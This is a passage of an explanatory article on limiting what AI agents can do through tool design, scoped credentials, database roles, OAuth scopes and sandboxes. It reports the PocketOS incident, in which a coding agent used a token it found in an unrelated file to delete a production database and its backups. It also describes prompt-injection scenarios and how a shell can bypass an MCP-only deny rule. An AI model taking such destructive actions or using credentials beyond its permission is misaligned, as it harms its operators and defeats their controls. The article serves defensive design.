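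When the rules can't settle whether a command is safe, many agents ask the user. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, advises users to check several things before approving a command they didn't write. These are exactly which files, account or machine it affects, whether the target is specific or depends on a broad wildcard, and whether they can reverse it. The list also includes whether the command could reveal a credential and whether a read-only command would do.

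Suppose a manager's agent wants to reduce some prices. With a purpose-specific tool, the approval screen might show

```
change_price(product_id = 88, new_price = 12.50)
```

and with a generic one

```sql
UPDATE products SET price = price * 0.9 WHERE category_id = 4
```

The `change_price` call specifies one product and its new price. To judge the SQL command, the manager has to read SQL and know how many products are in category 4, which the screen doesn't show. The developer of `change_price` answered most of the handbook's questions once, for every call, but a person who approves SQL has to answer them each time.

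*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had approved all actions in advance, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31 cases (some reports fall into both groups), the request showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. A short command such as `python3 setup.py` can look routine, but a user who approves it permits whatever the script contains. Incident reports include only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often people misjudge commands or whether they would have done better with named operations.

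Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, which *Shall We Approve?* cites as a sign that frequent prompts are a problem. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, likens this pattern to the way people get used to repeated security warnings. Many participants still wanted to decide case by case, and whether a permission was acceptable depended on its scope and the task. Participants were more willing to approve an action that fit what they had asked the agent to do.

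Those participants work with software professionally. Maria doesn't, so she would probably have to trust any SQL query her agent asked her to approve, but she can judge whether a customer should get $40 back for order 10482.

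## How do credentials and sandboxes limit what a command can do?

An argument policy has to predict what a query will do, whereas the database checks each read and write as it runs the query, using the permissions of the account that the server logged in with. If the shop gives `run_sql` an account with fewer permissions, that limits every query, including those nobody anticipated.

### A weaker account for `run_sql`

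Suppose the shop keeps its old account, which can read and write every table, for other tools and gives `run_sql` a new one for support agents in the north region. In PostgreSQL, if orders, tickets and customers each have a region column, the set-up could be:

```sql
CREATE ROLE support_north LOGIN;

CREATE VIEW north_customers WITH (security_barrier) AS
  SELECT customer_id, name FROM customers WHERE region = 'north';

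GRANT SELECT ON orders, tickets, north_customers TO support_north;

ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE tickets ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY north_orders ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO support_north USING (region = 'north');
CREATE POLICY north_tickets ON tickets
  FOR SELECT TO support_north USING (region = 'north');
```

The `GRANT` line lets the account read two tables and one view but not change them. The view leaves out addresses, as well as customers from other regions. The last two statements are row-level security policies, which limit the account to orders and tickets from the north region. PostgreSQL exempts superusers and, by default, a table's owner from these policies, so `run_sql` must not use either kind of account.

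The shop could instead have one support account and store Maria's region in a database setting that the policies read. But an agent that can run any SQL may be able to change that setting. Separate accounts avoid this, although the shop then needs one for each region.

A read-only transaction is easier to add. The server opens a transaction in which the database refuses changes, and runs the agent's query inside it. The account keeps all its rights, though, so if the server accepts several statements in one call, the agent can end the transaction and then make changes. The agent can also read everything the account can. A read-only transaction is therefore better as a second safeguard than as the only one.

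Stored functions need a separate check. Some run with their owner's rights, and by default PostgreSQL lets every account call a new function. A `SELECT` sent by `support_north` could therefore change a price by calling a function written for the finance department.

### What the new account leaves open

The table assumes that no stored function gives the agent extra rights.

| Hidden tool | Effect through `run_sql`, old account | Effect through `run_sql`, `support_north` |
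|---|---|---|
| `update_address` | Changes any address | None |
| `change_price` | Changes any price | None |
| `delete_customer` | Deletes any customer | None |
| `export_customers` | Reads the whole customer table | Reads names and customer numbers from the north region |
| `issue_refund` | Falsifies the refund record without sending money | None |

The other permitted tools can't all use `support_north`, because `add_ticket_note` has to write and `look_up_customer` has to return addresses. Each needs its own account, limited to what that tool does. Otherwise, the server will have to keep the old account for them.

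An agent can still read every order and ticket from the north region in two queries, far more than Maria needs at once. Customers also write addresses and phone numbers in their tickets, so the reduced customer view doesn't hide all personal data. The agent can still use `add_ticket_note` to pass another customer what it has read.

The shop could limit each call to 200 rows, but an agent can make many calls, so the server would also have to count each user's rows over a day. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and names two main unresolved gaps: limits on what permitted actions can add up to ("aggregation bounds") and enforcement at the moment of the call.

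### Scopes that grow during a task

OAuth scopes limit what the client can do with the token it presents to the tool server. Maria's token might have the scopes `orders:read` and `tickets:read`. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, a server that receives a request without a token should answer with the scopes the request needs, and the client should ask for only those.

If a later call needs another scope, the server should refuse it with HTTP status 403 and name the missing scope. The client can then ask the authorization server for a token with wider permissions, which is called a step-up request. For example, a finance agent could start with read access and request `refunds:write` only when it needs to issue a refund.

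The new token should keep the old scopes when it adds the new one, so that the user keeps the permissions needed for other work. The Agentic AI Foundation links this rule to long tasks that need more privileges as they go on. The rule also means that an agent given a step-up for one refund can issue others while the token is valid. If the agent reads a hostile delivery note ten minutes later, it still has the refund scope.

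WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that a step-up request doesn't establish how recently or how strongly a person proved their identity. RFC 9470, a separate standard, covers that, but MCP's authorization specification doesn't include it.

Some clients have also handled step-up requests badly. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor reported that they had to log out and start again to approve an additional scope. This was one report about one version, but a developer who runs into the problem may well request every scope at the first login.

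A scope limits the agent only if some component enforces it. Suppose Maria's token has only the `orders:read` scope, and the server accepts it but runs her agent's SQL under the old database account. The query can still change prices, because the database never receives the token. MCP's optional authorization rules cover the connection between client and server, so the server's developer has to translate scopes into database permissions.

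### Tokens for a user and an agent

`support_north` is still a shared account, so if someone uses it to read 30,000 orders overnight, nobody can tell from the database's log whether Maria or a colleague asked for them. The tool server can record the user with each query, but then the audit depends on the server's log being complete.

OAuth Token Exchange, a standard published in 2020, lets a gateway exchange the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. Its contents might be:

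```json
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "support-assistant" },
  "aud": "https://orders.shop.example",
  "scope": "orders:read"
}
```

Here `sub` is the user, `act` is the agent acting for the user, and `aud` is the only server that should accept the token. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends that tool servers permit only what both the user and the agent may do. If Maria may see orders from the north region and the agent may only read, the agent can read northern orders for her and do nothing else. This addresses the confused deputy problem that arises when an agent has more authority than its user. It doesn't stop prompt injection, because a stranger's instructions can still make the agent use any authority it shares with Maria.

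*AI-Auth* (2026), a July draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force that is not yet a standard, takes a similar approach. The user delegates authority to the agent, and systems use the user's identity to decide on access and keep an audit trail.

### One cloud tool with 15,000 operations

In May, Amazon's cloud business AWS (2026) released an MCP server with a tool that can call any of the more than 15,000 AWS operations, from reading a file to deleting a company's storage. A role filter could only allow or hide all of them.

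The server uses the caller's own credentials. It authenticates the request, adds a marker showing that the request came through an AWS-managed MCP server, and forwards it to the service concerned. That service then checks the caller's permissions in IAM, AWS's system for identities and access. The check therefore happens at the service that would cause the effect. This rule, from an example on AWS's security blog, blocks deletions in the storage service S3:

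```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["s3:DeleteObject", "s3:DeleteBucket"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
  }
}
```

An agent using the MCP server can't delete files, even with the credentials of a developer who has permission to delete them directly. The server lets agents run Python scripts in a sandbox that has no access to local files or a shell. AWS's audit service logs the server's activity.

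The rule applies only to requests that go through the MCP server, because only those carry the marker. If the agent also has a shell on the developer's computer, where the same credentials are stored, it can call AWS directly and bypass the rule. Giving the agent credentials that can't delete files prevents deletion by either route.

AWS originally had separate permissions for using the MCP server, including one for its read-only tool and one for its read-write tool. It has since dropped them and now relies on permissions for the services behind the tools. This simplifies administration, but according to AWS's troubleshooting guide, old rules denying the dropped permissions no longer have any effect. An administrator who relied on such a rule to block agents needs to replace it, or agents will have whatever access their users have.

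IAM also lacks some of the information needed for a good decision. Surapani and colleagues distinguish a record of who delegated authority to whom from a record of where the content behind an action came from. The caller's credentials and the MCP marker provide part of the first record, but neither shows whether the user or a hostile document prompted the agent to read a file. Surapani and colleagues want each action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three.

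### The token that deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its data on Railway, a cloud hosting service. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*, an agent in Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and backups on 24 April 2026. The agent had been working in staging, a test copy of the system.

Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes a social media post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. According to Crane, the agent ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage. It found a token in an unrelated file, used it to call Railway's API, and deleted the volume in nine seconds. Crane said he had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could delete volumes.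 The backups were in the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too.

Railway (2026) confirmed the main points, describing an agent that deleted a production database with a "long-lived account-scoped token it found on a developer's machine". Tom's Hardware linked that description to PocketOS. Abdelwahab reported on Railway's blog that the company had recovered all the data. Only Crane's account covers why he created the token and what Railway told him when he did.

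The agent sent its request straight to Railway's API, so a filter on Railway's tools would not have helped. Any agent that can read local files and send web requests has the tools to do the same. A token that could only manage web domains would have stopped the deletion, as would a sandbox that hid the file or blocked connections to Railway.

The agent later wrote that it had broken a rule against destructive commands, but the rule as quoted covered only commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is also weak evidence of why it acted.

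Railway's dashboard let users undo a deletion within 48 hours, but its API deleted volumes immediately. After the incident, Railway added the same 48-hour window to the API. An agent with an overly broad token can still take a database offline, but the database's owner now has two days to restore it.

### Files, processes and network destinations

When a tool runs programs, the operator also has to limit what those programs can do on the computer. A sandbox restricts which files a program can use, which other processes it can start or affect, and which network addresses it can reach.

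Containers are a common way to separate programs, but they share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, and a single flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container. In a paper about agents on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many computers, Podala Narasimha therefore recommends stronger isolation for code that an agent has written. Two options are gVisor, which handles the program's requests in a separate kernel that runs as ordinary software, and Kata Containers, which puts the program in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The paper's sample sandbox contains no access token, has a read-only main file system, gets one processor and 1 GiB of memory, and should last for only one session.

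The network blocks connections by default, so the agent can reach only the gateway, the model provider and DNS. Sandboxes usually have no outside connections. Tool servers keep the credentials and never return them in a result, so the agent can't leak them. The connection to the model provider has to stay open because the agent sends everything in its context there.

A sandbox and a restricted credential limit different things, so neither replaces the other. If a script in a well-isolated sandbox can connect to the shop's database under the old account, it can still change every price. A read-only database account doesn't stop a shell tool from reading a password file.

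One fixed set of sandbox rules often fits some tasks badly. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting the limits separately for each call. A program analyses the tool's code and lists its possible effects, such as writing files or sending data over the network. The tool's developer wraps those operations in small sandboxes, and the analysis checks that every one is wrapped. When the agent calls the tool, trusted client-side software compares the list with a policy for the current task and sends the limits for that call.

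For example, a tool that writes a file might also send usage statistics that its description doesn't mention. The code analysis finds the network connection, and a policy for confidential code can block it while allowing writes to the project folder.

The researchers tested a prototype on three scenarios, each with a version the user intended and a version that went wrong. They recorded sessions with two Claude Haiku models and replayed them to test every protection on equal terms.

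| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In one scenario, the agent copied a settings file into a project and then published the project on GitHub. This was harmless unless the file contained a secret key. The fixed sandbox applied the same restrictions whether or not the file contained a key, so it allowed the key to leak. The prototype could hide that one file from the publishing step or cut off that step's network access.

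Testing three scenarios can show that the idea works but not how often it would fail. The test also assumed a source that always gave the right policy, so it left out the hard problem of writing policies. The code analysis can't see inside shell commands, databases or web services. The prototype runs shell commands in a sandbox that holds back their changes to files until it has checked them. The analysis could find that `run_sql` connects to a database, but the database would still have to limit the query.

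### The same rule in two places

Podala Narasimha's framework combines these controls for agents that operate and repair software on Kubernetes. It assumes that an attacker already controls everything the agent does, so no safeguard may depend on the model's behaviour.

The paper calls lists of permitted tools "necessary but insufficient", because the same tool can do routine work or serious harm. A scaling tool sets how many copies of a program are running. Raising the checkout service from five copies to six is ordinary maintenance, but setting the number to zero takes the checkout offline. The gateway therefore sends both the tool's name and its arguments to a policy engine, which blocks requests to set the number to zero.

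Kubernetes' API server, which handles changes to the cluster, applies a rule that overlaps with the gateway's. The gateway can refuse a call earlier and has more information about it, such as which user made the request. But an agent with a stolen token might connect to the API server directly, where only the server's rule would apply. The server's rule is also meant to catch harmful calls that a misconfigured gateway lets through, for example when an attacker's log message leads an agent to scale the checkout service to zero.

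The sample rule for the API server wouldn't do this as written, because it covers only accounts in the agents' own namespace (a named division of the cluster). In the proposed design, tool servers in another namespace make the changes with their own accounts. The paper says elsewhere that the rules should cover tool servers too, so an operator would have to extend the sample before using it. Having two rules also doesn't help if neither rule covers a harmful action. For example, cutting a busy service from 50 copies to one passes both checks for zero copies, although in production the gateway would still require a person's approval.

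The framework also sorts tools into three tiers. Observe tools read, propose tools prepare a change for review, and act tools make the change. Deletions follow a separate, stricter rule.

| Kind of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, and a person reviews the proposal |
| Act | Automatic | Notifies a person | Needs approval |
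| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused by the API server |

Every act tool should have a propose version, so that an agent can prepare most repairs without having permission to make them. At Maria's shop, `run_sql` could belong to the observe tier if it used the `support_north` account. With the old account, it would belong to every tier, because one call could read a price, change it or delete the product.

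Podala Narasimha gives sensible reasons for the framework's detailed design but reports no measurements of how well it stops attacks or how much it slows agents down. The paper proposes tests that no one has run yet, including switching off the upper layers one at a time to find out whether the lower ones work alone.

### Services that offer only broad credentials

An operator can't create a narrower credential than the service offers. Crane's token and GitHub's classic `repo` scope are both broad. When no narrower credential is available, the operator has to enforce the limit in the tool or the gateway and keep the broad token where the agent can't read it.

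MCP doesn't yet have a standard way for servers to recognise an agent separately from its user. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) wrote in August that authorization is "built around a person approving access in a browser". That works for Maria at her desk, but less well for an agent that runs overnight or gives part of its work to another agent. According to the Model Context Protocol's roadmap, servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens for such cases, and the working group on agent identity was still forming.

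The group plans to let agents use identities issued by the cloud systems they run on, and to let users delegate their own identity. It also plans to add DPoP, which makes a client prove with each request that it holds a secret key. A token found in a file would then be useless unless the key was stored with it. In October, an update to WorkOS's *MCP's 2026 roadmap makes enterprise readiness a top priority* (2026) still listed agent identity as a priority for future work.

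## Why do developers give agents general-purpose tools?

Maria's shop keeps `run_sql` in the support role because the staff need it for reports, even though removing it would avoid most of the work of writing argument policies and creating narrower accounts. Software companies that give their agents a shell or a code interpreter have similar reasons, and some have published figures.

### Requests nobody planned for

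Suppose a manager asks which products customers returned most often in the week after a price rise. None of the shop's nine purpose-specific tools can look this up. An agent with `run_sql` can write the query in seconds, which saves a developer from writing, testing and installing a new tool for a question that may never come up again.

This problem is bigger for large services. Cloudflare, which runs network and hosting services for websites, first published separate MCP servers for individual products, each with a fixed set of tools. Its API has more than 2,500 endpoints (addresses that each accept particular requests), and Carey wrote in *Code Mode*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, that no collection of hand-maintained servers could keep up with it. The company therefore built one server with two tools (InfoQ, 2026). The agent writes JavaScript for both tools. `search` runs the code on a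 machine-readable description of the API, and `execute` runs it with access to the API itself. When Cloudflare adds a product, agents can find and use it without a new tool definition.

Models have also learned to use many general-purpose tools during training. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) summarise Steinberger's argument that manuals, tutorials and decades of questions and answers about Unix shells appear throughout models' training data, while tool schemas are much newer. To propose a code change on GitHub, an agent can write a command for `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, without looking up the syntax. If it needs to check an option, it can read the program's help text.

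Developers have disagreed about whether to give agents general-purpose tools since at least 2024. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued in the CodeAct paper, *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, that agents should act by writing code. In the SWE-agent paper, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) instead gave coding agents commands designed for language models, because they thought interfaces made for people don't suit the models well. Some later agents have worked with very little special design. Alier Forment and colleagues tested pi and Tau, two deliberately minimal agents with no MCP support, and both completed every run of a GitHub task from the command line.

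### Data the model doesn't have to read

Language models process text in pieces called tokens, which are often shorter than a word and are unrelated to access tokens. Providers charge by the token, and a model's context can hold only a limited number.

Suppose Maria wants the average shipping delay for last month's 3,000 orders. An agent with only `look_up_order` would need 3,000 calls. If each call and its result took 100 tokens, the model would process 300,000 tokens and then have to calculate the average. With `run_sql`, the database calculates the average and returns one number.

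In November 2025, Anthropic made a similar case in *Code execution with MCP*. In its example, a user asks an agent to download a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a sales record in Salesforce. With ordinary tool calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, first as the result of one call and then as an argument to another. For a two-hour meeting, the second pass could add 50,000 tokens. If the agent writes a short program instead, the transcript can go from one service to the other without entering the model's context.

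In a post, Anthropic wrote that loading only the tool definitions needed for an example task would reduce token use from 150,000 to 2,000, and called this a 98.7% saving in time and cost. The post doesn't describe a test, and time and cost may not fall by the same percentage as token use because they also depend on other factors.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reported a smaller saving later that month. When Claude called tools from code on complex research tasks, average token use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a public benchmark. Anthropic didn't say how many tasks it used.

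Other developers have reported savings. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) reports that replacing individual tools with one `run_python` tool cut token overhead by 53% on identical tasks. AIMultiple, an analyst firm, tested code execution with a single MCP server and found that input fell from 770,852 tokens to 165,496, while output rose from 4,345 to 9,585 because the model had to write programs. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, but even at five times the price, the total cost in this test would have fallen by about 73%.

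Code execution can also keep private data away from the model. Anthropic describes a client that replaces customers' names and email addresses with placeholders before the data reaches the model, and restores the real values when another tool needs them. But code execution requires a secure sandbox with resource limits and monitoring, which ordinary tool calls don't.

An operator can get these savings without giving the agent a broad tool for the system behind the server. In Anthropic's design, the agent's program calls named tools such as `get_expenses(user_id, quarter)`, and the developer chooses which ones it can call. Each call still includes the tool's name and arguments. Cloudflare's `execute` can send any API request its credential permits. Carey says users choose those permissions when they connect, and Cloudflare warns in its documentation that code execution "does not replace authorization".

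### The token cost of 500 tools

A client usually sends every tool definition again with each request to the model. We can estimate how many tokens this would take for a server with 500 narrow tools from Anthropic's figures for five servers. Their 58 tool definitions take about 55,000 tokens in total, or about 950 each. The average per server ranges from about 600 for the monitoring services Sentry and Grafana to 1,900 for Slack.

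If each tool definition takes 950 tokens, 500 definitions take 475,000 tokens. Two generic tools can take far fewer. For example, Cloudflare's `search` and `execute` take about 1,000 tokens together.

Prompt caching reduces the price of definitions that a client sends repeatedly. The provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when the next request begins the same way. If the definitions take D tokens, the agent makes n requests, and cached input costs a fraction r of the normal price, then the cost, expressed in full-price tokens, is

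> D × (1 + (n − 1) × r).

The table assumes 20 requests and, for illustration, a cached price of one tenth the normal price, ignoring any surcharge for storing the prompt. It also includes a role filter that leaves 40 tools and a tool search that initially finds what the agent needs.

| Definitions the model sees | Tokens per request | 20 requests, no caching | 20 requests with caching, in full-price tokens |
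|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 narrow tools | 475,000 | 9,500,000 | 1,377,500 |
| 40 narrow tools after role filtering | 38,000 | 760,000 | 110,200 |
| A search tool and the narrow tools it finds | 3,500 | 70,000 | 10,150 |
| Two generic tools | 1,000 | 20,000 | 2,900 |

Caching lowers the cost in every row by the same percentage, so 500 narrow tools still cost 475 times as much as two generic ones. Caching also doesn't free any space in the context, so the 500 definitions still wouldn't fit in a context of 200,000 tokens.

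Tool search makes a much bigger difference. The developer marks most tools to be loaded later, and the model starts with only a search tool. When the agent searches for "github", for example, the matching tool definitions enter its context. Anthropic estimates that the search tool uses about 500 tokens and the three to five tools a task typically needs use about 3,000. Prompt caching still works because the deferred definitions are not in the initial prompt.

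With tool search, the 500 narrow tools use only 50,000 more tokens than the two generic tools over 20 uncached requests. The real difference is probably smaller, because the table leaves out what an agent must read to use a generic tool. To write a query for `run_sql`, for instance, it has to learn the names of the database's tables and columns. A developer whose only concern is the length of the tool list therefore has little reason to replace narrow tools with a generic one.

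Tool search adds a step before the first useful call, and Carey points out that someone has to maintain and evaluate the search function. If the search misses the right tool, the agent may act as if no such tool exists.

The savings also depend on the original length of the tool definitions. Carey compares Cloudflare's two tools with a server that would need 1.17 million tokens, or about 470 per endpoint. According to Glama's *Cloudflare MCP Server*, a directory page, the same API would take about 244,000 tokens with minimal schemas, or about 100 per endpoint. At that rate, 500 tools would need about 50,000 tokens. Cloudflare's own saving would fall only from 99.9% to 99.6%, but 244,000 tokens could fit in a large context window, while Carey says 1.17 million was more than the most advanced models could hold. These figures measure the tokens used by definitions, not whether agents completed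 more tasks.

At Maria's shop, ten tools of 950 tokens each would take 9,500 tokens, and the support role's five tools would take half that. Anthropic recommends tool search for lists of ten or more tools and says it is less useful for shorter ones. The shop has a good reason to want `run_sql` that is unrelated to saving tokens.

### Choosing from a long list

A long list of tools can also cause mistakes. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing incorrect arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. With tool search, accuracy on Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

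Anthropic gives no sample sizes for these results either. The newer model gained less, perhaps because it already chose better from the full list, so the figures may overstate the benefit for late-2026 models.

A shorter tool list doesn't help every small model. In Uppala's second experiment, filtering improved Llama's performance on benign requests but worsened Qwen's.

### Vercel's change from 17 tools to two

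Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, has an internal agent called d0 that answers questions about company data by writing SQL. *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* (December 2025) describes how Vercel's developers replaced most of d0's tools with a shell. The old version had tools for tasks such as searching the schema, planning a query and checking syntax. The developers had to patch it for every unusual case and adjust it for every new model. The new version uses ordinary Unix programs such as `grep` to read files that describe the data, and then writes its query.

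Vercel tested both versions on five queries. The old version answered four and the new one answered all five, so the rise from 80% to 100% in the post is a difference of one query. Average time fell from 274.8 to 77.4 seconds, and average token use fell from about 102,000 to 61,000.

The post's step counts are inconsistent. It gives an average of about 12 steps per query for the old version, or about 60 steps across five queries, but it also describes one failed query that took 100 steps. Vercel may have left that query out of the average.

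Vercel's post describes one remaining tool, but its code shows two, a shell and `ExecuteSQL`. The old version also had `ExecuteSQL`, along with 16 other tools, so Vercel didn't replace narrow access to its data with broad access. The agent mostly lost tools for planning and checking.

The post credits part of the result to well-organised files with consistent names and clear definitions. It warns that an agent with a shell would only produce bad queries faster if the data were poorly documented.

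Goyal (2026), in *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, tested whether a shell is also a good way to query data. Goyal's company, Braintrust, sells software for evaluating AI systems, and it worked with Vercel on the test. Agents answered questions about a collection of GitHub issues and proposed code changes. One agent had SQL, another had bash (a common shell), and a third had only basic tools for searching and reading files. The first results were:

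| Tools | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | 155,531 | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
| Bash | 52.7% | 1,062,031 | $3.34 | 401 seconds |
| File search and reading | 63.0% | 1,275,871 | $3.89 | 126 seconds |

The agent with bash wrote sophisticated commands but was less accurate than the agent with the simpler file tools, so familiarity with the language evidently wasn't enough to make it more accurate.

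Some of the difference came from faults in the test. The two companies found slow code in the shell program, an error in loading the data and five questions with wrong or ambiguous expected answers. The gap narrowed considerably after they fixed these. An agent with both SQL and bash consistently reached 100% by checking its query results against the files, but it used about twice as many tokens as the SQL agent. Goyal doesn't give the number of questions or the final score for bash alone.

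Maria's reports also use structured data. On this evidence, the shop should prefer `run_sql` to a shell. A shell would probably be slower and more expensive, and it could affect more than the database.

### The same tasks through MCP and the command line

Developers often present this as a choice between MCP and the command line. Practitioners have published estimates that MCP uses about 3 to 35 times as many tokens as the command line, but they used different agents and tasks. Alier Forment and colleagues measured the difference on one fixed task. An agent had to find an issue in a GitHub repository, create a branch, apply a supplied change, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a directory. The researchers tested seven agent harnesses and five models, though not in every combination, and checked the repository afterwards instead of relying on the agents' reports.

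Some agents had GitHub's MCP server, with 44 tools, while others had a shell and `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool. The researchers could compare the two fairly in 13 pairs of runs. In one pair, the MCP run cost 0.43 times as much as the command-line run, and in another it cost 29 times as much. They called the comparison inconclusive.

The choice of harness affected cost more consistently. Even when all the agents used only the command line, the minimal harnesses pi and Tau were 5 to 28 times cheaper than the five harnesses that support MCP. An operator who switches from one of those five to a minimal harness could easily mistake the savings from the new harness for savings from dropping MCP.

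Failures were about equally common with both interfaces, but failed runs accounted for 12.9% of spending with MCP and 2.2% with the command line. These figures come from a single software task, mostly with one run of each configuration. The task also used GitHub, a popular service with a mature command-line program, `gh`, that models have been trained on. A company's private order system would have no such program.

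In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) separated the form of an interface from what it allows. They gave agents the same operations as either MCP tools or text commands, and ran both through the same code. The command line accepted only a fixed list of registered commands, so neither version let an agent run arbitrary programs.

Six models tried tasks in three simulated environments (a household, an online shop and a set of science experiments) using either a command line or MCP. The command line scored higher in ten of the 18 combinations of model and environment, and MCP in the other eight. Even for the same model, the better interface could depend on the environment. Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 with the command line and 20.1 with MCP in the household, but 59.5 with the command line and 64.4 with MCP in the online shop. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the strongest model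 in the household and science tests, the two scores never differed by more than 3.8 points.

These results don't support a general rule that agents work better with commands. They also show that comparing a shell with a list of MCP tools can mix up the effects of the calls' form and of what the calls can do. According to Shi, Pang and Li, a 2026 study of agents for office systems by Béchard and colleagues likewise found that how developers had packaged the operations explained a substantial part of the difference between terminal agents and MCP tools.

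Some developers have already chosen general-purpose tools over MCP. When Willison linked to Anthropic's code-execution post in November 2025, he wrote that he no longer used MCP at all with coding agents because he found command-line programs and code libraries more effective. But he was describing programming on his own computer, and an employer choosing tools for a support department has other things to consider.

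### The advantages of narrow tools

A typed argument lets the server catch some mistakes before the tool runs. If Maria's agent calls `look_up_order` with a four-digit number, the schema rejects it, and the agent can try again. But if the agent writes a SQL report and forgets to limit it to the north region, the query is still valid, so the database returns a plausible total for the whole company and Maria may never notice.

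The tests by Shi, Pang and Li offer some evidence that structured calls are easier to write correctly. In the online shop, all six models failed less often with MCP than with text commands, by 1.1 to 8.9 percentage points. More of the failures with commands came from text the software couldn't interpret. However, two of the six models still scored higher with commands.

A tool's schema can leave out details about how to call it. For example, it can require a date to be a string without showing which format the service accepts. In its internal tests, Anthropic found that adding sample calls to tool definitions raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%. The samples make the definitions longer, so they take up some of the space that a short tool list frees.

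Structured results help other software too. The output of a shell command is usually free text, so a program that processes it has to rely on the text's layout to find each value. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a command that starts printing an extra header line, which makes a later count wrong. An MCP tool can instead return a number in a named field.

Named operations also make logs easier to analyze. The shop can count calls to `issue_refund` and investigate if one agent makes 40 in an hour. To count price changes made through `run_sql`, it would have to parse every query in the log. With code execution, one tool call may contain a loop that makes hundreds of changes, but the tool log will record only the program, so the service behind the tool has to keep its own record of each change. As the earlier approval screens showed, a person can also check a call to `change_price`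 more easily than a SQL command.

Developers can set permissions by tool name. If each tool does one thing, a manager who doesn't know SQL can decide whether support should be allowed to do it. The server can also limit individual arguments, for example by setting a maximum refund or a list of permitted regions.

The main drawback of narrow tools is the work of building and maintaining them. They can also be hard for an agent to use, because developers often make them by wrapping an existing API, which may require an internal code when the user has given only a name.

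### The Agent-First Tool API experiment

In *Agent-First Tool APIs* (May 2026), Pan and Hou tried to fix this problem without making the tools generic. Their system manages work orders for companies with many stores. A conventional API requires a store's exact identifier, but one of their redesigned tools accepts "downtown branch" and finds the matching store. If two stores match, the tool prompts the agent to choose. A tool can also preview a change, check the result afterwards and suggest a correction after an error. Each response includes the evidence for a match and possible next steps.

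The researchers tested their own design on 50 tasks with one model, MiniMax-M2.7. They compared it with the same model using conventional API calls, for which it had full documentation and examples.

| Measure | Conventional API | Redesigned tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 32 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Errors from invented or wrong identifiers | 14 | 2 |
| Errors from which the agent recovered | 2 of 16 | 8 of 11 |
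| Tasks that needed human help | 11 | 3 |
| Average API calls per task | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Average time | 3.1 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| Average tokens | 1,840 | 2,520 |

Agents completed more tasks with the redesigned tools but took longer and used more tokens. Elsewhere in the paper, Pan and Hou claim a net saving of 680 tokens and 1.3 seconds per task, but their experiment measured an increase of 680 tokens and 1.5 seconds. They don't reconcile the two, and the measured figures are more reliable.

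The design changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether the gain came from matching descriptions, previews or suggested next steps. The large fall in identifier errors suggests the matching mattered most. Both versions used specific operations, so the experiment doesn't compare narrow tools with generic ones. The result supports the older idea behind SWE-agent that an interface designed for a model can help that model.

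The system's permission rules use the named operations and their arguments. The server first checks whether the role may use the tool and then whether the record belongs to a store that the user may access. It raises the risk level if a call affects more than ten records, and high-risk calls need a person's approval. Over four weeks, agents and users made 1,247 calls that changed data, and the system raised the risk level unnecessarily for 23 of them. Such rules are far easier to apply to a tool that updates tickets than to an arbitrary SQL command.

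### Tests of capability and tests of security

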